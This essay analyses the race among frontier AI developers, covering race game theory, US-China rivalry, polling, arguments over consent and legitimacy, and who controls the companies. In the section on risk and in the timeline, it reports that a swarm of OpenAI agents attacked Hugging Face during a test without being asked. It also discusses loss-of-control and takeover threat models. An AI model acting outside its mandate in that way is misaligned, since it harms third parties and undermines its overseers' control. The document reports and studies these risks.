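# The race among AI developers and whether the public wants it

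## What is being claimed, and about whom

The few companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems compete with one another. Their competition became a public matter after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the autumn of 2026, several of those involved were saying openly that the race had become too fast. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow down on their own and therefore ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

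Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The Trump administration treats slowing down as a danger too.

### Four claims in one

Critics often complain that a few companies are racing ahead with something dangerous that most people do not want. This complaint contains four claims, and each depends on different evidence.

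1. Competition makes AI developers go faster, or take more risk, than they would choose to without rivals.
2. A small number of people make the decisions.
3. Most of the public wants a slower pace.
4. The present course is therefore illegitimate, or at least ought to change.

The claim about competition is that developers are in a race dynamic, in which each speeds up or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. Testing this means asking what the same developers would do without rivals, and they might do much the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. He also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Somebody who believes that has a reason to hurry even without competitors, so a few people could be making all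 the decisions without being under competitive pressure. Conversely, two hundred developers could cut corners under pressure from one another, with nobody in particular in charge.

What the public wants is a separate question. People may want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs, whether or not any company is racing, or they may accept a reckless race because they expect to gain from it. "Slower" is also vague. Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, and he says explicitly that this does not mean halting the training of models. A pause, the extreme case of pacing, would halt training. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not chosen between pacing and a pause, or said what they would give up for either. To find out what people would give up, pollsters use a trade-off question,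 which makes respondents choose between two goods, such as caution and staying ahead of China.

Facts about companies and voters alone can't establish the fourth claim, which also depends on whose consent a developer needs. The companies sell their products under elected governments, and anyone who thinks that is enough consent can accept the other three claims and still deny that anything illegitimate is happening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects the conclusion for a different reason. Axios quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the danger is as great as Coxon believes, the course should change even if most people like it.

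### The developers and their prizes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. As of December 2026, the American ones are OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Amodei, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini; Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg, which makes Muse; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Some recent accounts, including Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, call xAI "SpaceXAI". The leading Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. When the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, graded nine leading developers on safety in July 2026, it graded these eight and France's Mistral, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

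How many of these count as frontier developers is disputed. In September 2026, the commentator Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the decisions lie with even fewer people than the list suggests. Two months later, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tied at 62 on a widely used capability index, unless one ran Anthropic's model at its most expensive setting. The tie does not refute Alberto's argument, which also drew on revenue and a mathematical breakthrough. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail by six to twelve months.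 Whether the Chinese laboratories are frontier developers therefore depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count as near the frontier.

The companies compete for customers, capital and chips. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to $8 per million tokens (word fragments) a customer sends and $40 per million the model returns. Eight days later OpenAI launched its flagship at the same prices, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, highlights a warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to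 competitors". Nvidia remains a major supplier of chips, but Google designs its own and had nearly 100 outside customers for them by November, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026).

Competition for staff can reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that the companies they had turned down then took an interest in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi bases most of his case against the idea on this concession, objecting that Anthropic's example draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as racing to be responsible.

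The last prize is to be first with AI systems that speed up AI research. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This prize differs from the others because a lead could keep growing, as better models speed up the research that produces better models. A company that expects this will fear that if it falls behind, it can never catch up. The fear may be premature, since Anthropic's position in November 2026 was that AI could not yet build its successor, though it might be able to soon.

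### Two races

The contest between companies is easy to confuse with the contest between the United States and China. An executive who says "we cannot slow down, because our rivals would not" may mean another American company or may mean DeepSeek, and the two call for different responses. An American law could slow all five American companies together, but no legislature has power over both the American and the Chinese ones. A common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every frontier developer at once, would therefore need some agreement between Washington and Beijing. Amodei's plan has one step for coordination among companies in democratic countries and another for coordination with authoritarian governments.

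The prizes differ too, with the companies' stakes fairly concrete and the national one often left as a slogan. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but asks what leading would consist of: which capabilities, by how much, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

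The races also speed each other up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China roughly six to seven months behind the US, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work closely. These are one analyst's estimates of something hard to observe, but if they are roughly right, China's speed depends partly on how fast American companies go.

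### What "risky" covers

People in this dispute use "risk" for at least four different things. Misuse is deliberate harm by people with a capable model in their hands, and Amodei's examples are cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The case everybody cites is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents, in the middle of a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. The damage was small. Amodei's worry is about a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities. Job loss comes under what he calls "serious economic disruption". Concentrated power is one of the two major dangers that Altman names, according to Kumari: too much of it in the hands of one person or company. (Loss of human control is the other.)

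A slower pace would affect these concerns in different ways. Extra time helps against loss of control only if researchers use it to learn how to control the systems. Job loss follows from AI that works well, so a slower pace would mainly give workers and governments longer to adjust. Slowing down could even make concentration of power worse, since a speed limit on every company might protect whichever one was ahead when it took effect. A researcher who fears extinction and a clerk who fears losing their job may therefore both ask for a slower pace while wanting quite different policies, and a poll that counts them together will not show that difference.

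### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard picture of a race that nobody wants is the prisoner's dilemma. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two prisoners are held apart, and each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. In the table, two AI developers, A and B, take the prisoners' place, and each can either slow down or race. The first number in each box is A's result and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

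| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A therefore does better to race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had slowed down. A unilateral slowdown, in which one developer slows down without any commitment from the others, gives that developer the worst result in the table. A common rule removes the two outcomes in which only one developer slows down, leaving a choice between 3 each and 2 each.

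This argument depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose each company would rather that both slow down than that it race alone, perhaps because it thinks even the winner would lose control of its system. The 3s and 4s then change places, and slowing down becomes the best reply to a rival that slows down. The remaining obstacle is a lack of trust. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express summarises a formal race model that also includes this case. A promise that each company could check might then be enough, whereas with the original numbers each would still gain by breaking it, so some penalty would be necessary. Public statements do not reveal which table is correct, because in both a company will sincerely call on everyone to slow down while it continues to race.

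The table also has numbers only for A and B. It can explain why two companies go faster than either likes, but it leaves out the people who live with the results. Learning what those people want requires surveys.

### Samples and margins of error

A poll questions a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand people to estimate what a whole population thinks. How the pollster finds these people matters more than how many there are. In a probability-based sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, so everybody has a known chance of selection. Many cheaper polls recruit volunteers, often online, then adjust the results to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Adjustment cannot fully correct for differences between the volunteers and the population that nobody measured. In polls about AI, the obvious worry is that people who answer online surveys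 for small payments may be unusually comfortable with computers.

The margin of error is how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. It is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For 1,000 people, that is about 3 percentage points, which means that if the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

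The margin of error applies to a single percentage, and the margin on the gap between two answers can be nearly twice as large. If an imaginary poll of 1,000 people found 48% for slowing down and 43% against, the 5-point lead could be due to chance. The margin covers only random sampling error. A slanted question, or one about something the respondents had never considered, can skew a result by far more than 3 points.

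### Timeline

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.
- **December 2023:** Google unveils Gemini.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic releases its Mythos model to a handful of trusted organisations only.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test.
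- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and six technology executives sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **9–18 November 2026:** Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all release new flagship models.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic announces that it has put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

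## The case for continuing because a rival would

Developers who think their own product may be dangerous usually give the same reason for building it: somebody is going to build it, and it had better be us. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build highly advanced AI, whatever any one developer does.
2. It matters who does so first, because developers differ in how careful they are and in what they would do with the power.
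3. A careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, set standards that others copy, and influence the law.
4. A developer that leaves the frontier gives all this up and barely delays the technology.

People who accept this argument believe that one developer stopping alone would not help, but they can still want everyone to slow down, as Amodei and Altman have both since said they do.

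### What the founders wrote

Altman made the argument about half a year before OpenAI's launch. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, he wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk's lawsuit against Altman later made public this email and many of the others in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

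Altman offered no evidence that stopping was impossible. He thought the new project would be better than Google because a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. A month later, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to correspondence OpenAI has published. Another email from the lawsuit, in The Tech Emails Files, contains the warning that "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", referring to Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) OpenAI's case for going first therefore rested largely on who would own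 and control the result.

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further by describing a situation in which OpenAI should give up the lead. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. This follows from the argument, since nobody needs to overtake a leader who is already careful. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and the clause doesn't cover a careless rival in the lead, so OpenAI would keep racing when a race was most dangerous.

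The charter also justifies staying at the frontier on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds the technical reason that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the promise to step aside. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a 180-degree shift, although the old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

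By 2021, OpenAI was itself one of the developers that a worried researcher might want to get ahead of. Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic that year. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that their thesis began from the belief that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded laboratories reached the frontier. The forum commenter kouteiheika quotes a text that describes Anthropic's position as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's founders also believed that safety research needs experiments on frontier models. Those models are expensive, so a company that wants to study them needs investors and something to sell.

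Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence on the law is modest. He writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates had pressed for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on what AI does to jobs, and adds, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." A critic could take this as a sign that being at the frontier gives a developer little influence. Amodei's explanation is that more became possible only once the evidence of AI's power and risks was undeniable. His main example is Anthropic's own Mythos model, which showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. The example supports the claim that a developer at the frontier can supply evidence nobody else has, but Anthropic had to build the hazardous model to supply it.

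### From a rival company to a rival country

In the national version of the argument, the rival is China rather than Google. Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He said that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. He concluded that America could not pause because China would not, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. In June, he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He also told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation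 and safety in tech race with China*.

Trump reasoned from the same premise in late August when he warned that public opposition to new data centres risked giving China the upper hand. When he and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts.

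A more elaborate version appeared in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes his warning that the Chinese Communist Party would realise the importance of AGI, and his call for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power plants to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner also addressed people who feared losing control of AI more than losing to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by spending the time on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a similar plan, in which allied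 democracies build quickly, deny their rivals key chips, and offer other countries the benefits of AI on condition that they become democracies too.

Aschenbrenner argues that moving fast now creates a lead that would allow time for caution later. Bessent's argument, "We can't pause," applies however far ahead the United States is, so it sets no point at which the country could safely use its lead to slow down.

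American officials have also used "winning" in two senses. The Biden administration worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. If America lost that contest for market share, it would lose money and influence, but its defence budget would hardly become irrelevant, so Bessent's language in September only makes sense if the prize is something like AGI. Policy has also been inconsistent. The government has let Nvidia send its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not always behaved as if it were in a race.

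### An argument that every rival can use

OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders thought the field needed another company even though it already had both. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, applied the same reasoning to China. In remarks reported by NDTV Profit, he said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this was why it was pushing for leadership in AI. Bessent could have said the same about the United States. Since every competitor can use this argument to justify continuing, it can't show which of them should lead.

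Developers can reply that some of those who use the argument are right and others are wrong. This is fair, but a developer then needs evidence that it is more careful than its rivals, and each developer judges that for itself. Outsiders do not always agree. kouteiheika quoted Anthropic's "calculated bet" to mock it, pointing to the company's military work and predicting that the rich and powerful would end up with a monopoly on the technology.

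Even developers who judge risks honestly may build an unsafe system. Suppose ten developers each try in good faith to decide whether a system is safe to build. Nine conclude that it is not, but the tenth, the most optimistic, builds it. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome because anyone can act alone.

The argument also assumes that others would quickly replace a developer that left, so leaving would barely delay the technology, and yet that the developer makes the world safer by staying, which requires that others could not fully replace it. These assumptions are in tension, but both can be true if a rival could easily replace the developer's engineering but not its safety research or its example. Amodei's hope that competitors will copy good practices depends on this difference.

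### How close and how careless the rivals are

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful developer would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it built superintelligence first, and that its rivals would have a 15% chance. If the careful developer stays out of the race, the risk is 15%. If it joins and has a 30% chance of being first, the risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15%, or 12%. Joining therefore seems to reduce the risk by 3 percentage points.

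If another competitor makes everybody hurry, and this raises every developer's risk by a quarter, the total goes from 12% back to 15%, cancelling the gain. If the rivals were only slightly more careless, with a 7% risk, joining would lower the total from 7% to 6.4%, and it would become harmful if hurrying raised everyone's risk by just a tenth. Nobody knows the real figures. The argument is strongest when the rivals are much more careless, the race is close, and one more competitor hardly speeds it up.

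Amodei's estimates are awkward for people who cite China as a reason not to slow down. He estimates that the leading American companies are closer to one another than the Chinese companies are to them. The pressure to keep going should therefore be greatest among the American companies, which a single legislature could slow down together. The United States has a larger lead over China, so it has more room to slow down before losing that lead.

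How soon someone else would build the technology also matters. In support of Altman's "almost definitely not", Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. But the frontier companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars between them, and most of those 72 projects could not take their place if they stopped. "Somebody will build it" is therefore more convincing as a claim about the next few decades than about the next few years, and a few years could matter a great deal to safety researchers. A developer would answer that it can't make the other big spenders stop, which is true and is a reason to want a common rule.

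### Whether China is racing

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that American-linked actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. He and the researcher Kristy Loke give their evidence in The Wire China: most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They write that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, and that the race to AGI is between American companies.

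Transformer adds later evidence, though its author is one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors and so is not an independent source. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would need.

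There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, although they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. If the accusation is correct, it shows that the companies are determined to keep up, but not that they are trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues also limit their conclusion to how China talks and behaves in public.

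All this counts strongly against the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, but much less against Bessent's claim that China would not pause. A country could keep building AI for its factories and hospitals while the United States paused, and take the lead without ever trying to race. The dialogue Bessent now manages will not settle whether China would pause because, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it covers model testing and serious incidents but contains no commitment to slow down.

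### Talking a race into existence

Even a mistaken belief in a race can be dangerous. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The risks include giving people a reason to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. For example, Americans who believe that China is racing might spend more and regulate less. Chinese officials might then conclude that they had better race too, which would seem to prove the Americans right.

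At least one report describes this process. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer recounts that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it concerns the people an agreement would need.

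AI developers and investors can also benefit from talk of a race. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this remark alongside several senators' calls to beat China. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. These interests don't make the warnings false, but the warnings need more support than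 the word of people who benefit from them.

Aschenbrenner replies that Beijing would take AGI seriously anyway once the technology's power became obvious. If he is right, softer language in Washington would only leave America less prepared. Both sides therefore accept that China might start racing, but they disagree about whether American behaviour or the technology itself would prompt it to. The two are hard to separate, because fast American progress makes the technology's power obvious. That progress also gives rivals more to copy, as Lawfare points out.

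### What the winner would get

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks those who want to race what they would do after winning. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China and then stood by while China caught up, it is hard to see what the United States would have gained.

Being first to build advanced AI is most valuable if it brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the race has a single decisive moment only if AI improves itself so suddenly that whoever crosses a certain threshold first leaves everyone else behind. But a system that changes that fast is also the hardest to control, because its makers have no time to find and fix its faults at one level before it reaches the next. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence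 would give a decisive military advantage, which is the reason governments would race to build it, then racing also raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology, and of undermining liberal democracy.

Aschenbrenner answers this with a plan to use America's lead to work on safety, but the plan assumes a lot. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before America built superintelligence, that an American monopoly could put a dictator in power at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. Aschenbrenner could reply that a Chinese monopoly would be worse, since he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

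Supporters of racing can also argue more moderately that AI will improve quickly but not overnight, and that a lead of some months is worth having, for instance in cyber defence. This seems to me the most defensible version of the national argument, and it gives the United States a good reason not to fall behind. But it doesn't support the claim that "nothing else would matter". If the lead is valuable but not decisive, a government can weigh the loss of a few months of it against whatever safety those months would provide.

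## The case that a few people are imposing a risk on everyone

The sums in favour of joining the race compare one chance of disaster with another. They leave out the question of who is entitled to take such a chance with other people's lives, which many critics of the race consider the main one. Their argument runs:

1. The developers themselves say that the technology they are building could kill or disempower a very large number of people.
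2. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
3. No public body has authorised the developers to run this risk on the public's behalf.
4. The gains go disproportionately to the people who decide.
5. Nobody may expose others to a grave danger, largely for their own gain, without either the others' agreement or permission from a body entitled to give it.

If all this is right, the developers should stop until they have the agreement or the permission. The first four steps are claims of fact, and the fifth is a moral principle. Because the argument starts from what developers believe, critics can make it without knowing the odds of disaster. Similarly, a man who fires a gun into a crowd, believing the gun is loaded, does wrong even if it is empty.

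### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, or how large a majority would count as strong.

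More than 70,000 people have signed the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. A petition can't show how many people disagree with it, but this list does show that support crosses party lines. The institute's earlier open letter, from March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. The Statement makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the prohibition.

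Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed the Statement but describes it differently, as a proposal "to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. By that description, a developer that could prove its system safe would meet his requirement, even if the public disliked the system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, including the people who built it. If they are right, nobody would gain from building it, and a public vote in favour would be a vote for everyone to die. Their argument therefore hardly depends on public consent, and they would want an international ban even if superintelligence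 were popular.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, makes an argument mostly about power. In December 2025 he asked whether Americans were comfortable with very rich men shaping the future "without any democratic input or oversight", according to Common Dreams' *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’*. He named Musk and Zuckerberg, along with Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Peter Thiel, who invest in AI but do not run any of the five leading American developers. Nine months later he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

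Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, made the complaint after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of his resignation post. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. The founders made the same argument in 2021. Coxon replied that entering the race for that reason "is a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office messaging program). He thinks a company has no right to make that bet, even if it is a good one.

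Coxon had little to gain financially by speaking. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His testimony therefore supports the charge that Anthropic is imposing a risk on people without their permission, but not the charge that it has already been careless.

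### What developers admit and what they gain

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

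Some people suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon denied this, and said that executives express more fear in private than to the press. That is hearsay, so Hubinger's signed estimate is better evidence. Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement, but his company has made a smaller admission. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, points out that Meta promised in 2025 to "stop development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely. Meta probably would not have promised this if it thought the situation could never arise.

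The claim that no public body has authorised the risk is nearly true. The closest exception is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it was reorganising its business. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the memorandum gives a safety committee at OpenAI's nonprofit explicit authority to halt the release of a model. But the attorney general's job was to protect a charity's assets, not to decide whether Californians should accept a chance of extinction, and he could not have decided that for people elsewhere.

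Who gains is less clear. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders kept about 3.2% of its ordinary shares after the flotation, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, had interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it made about $41 million in grants that year, which is about 0.02% of that sum. The money and power go mostly to insiders, but the medical benefits would go mostly to other people if Amodei is right about what AI will cure.

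Critics could argue that AI developers need the public's consent to impose this risk even if the developers gain nothing from it. A surgeon who earns nothing from an operation still needs the patient's consent.

### Who controls the companies

Company filings and reports about them show fairly well how few people control the AI developers. Control can mean holding most of the shareholder votes, which usually brings the power to choose the board, or being able to remove the chief executive.

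Musk has both at xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Before SpaceX listed its shares in 2026, he held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing with the American stock-market regulator, says he will be able to decide who sits on the board. Only holders of a special class of shares can vote to remove him as chief executive, and he controls that class too. In a letter that Fortune (2026) describes, investors complained that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, told Wang and Binnie that this provision was "not common", because boards usually decide whether a chief executive stays. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected that Musk's extra votes never expire.

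Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), so he elects the board that could dismiss him. Neither Hassabis nor Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, controls Google. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held just over half of Alphabet's votes between them, according to its annual statements to shareholders. Either man would need the other, or outside shareholders, to win a vote.

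Anthropic has divided control between two groups. The first is its seven co-founders, who vote among themselves on how to use a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats.

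NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. It would have to work through the directors it appoints and replace them if they refused. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might keep the trust loyal to Anthropic's mission or make it less independent of the founders. Frazier also found no rule in the prospectus requiring the company to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

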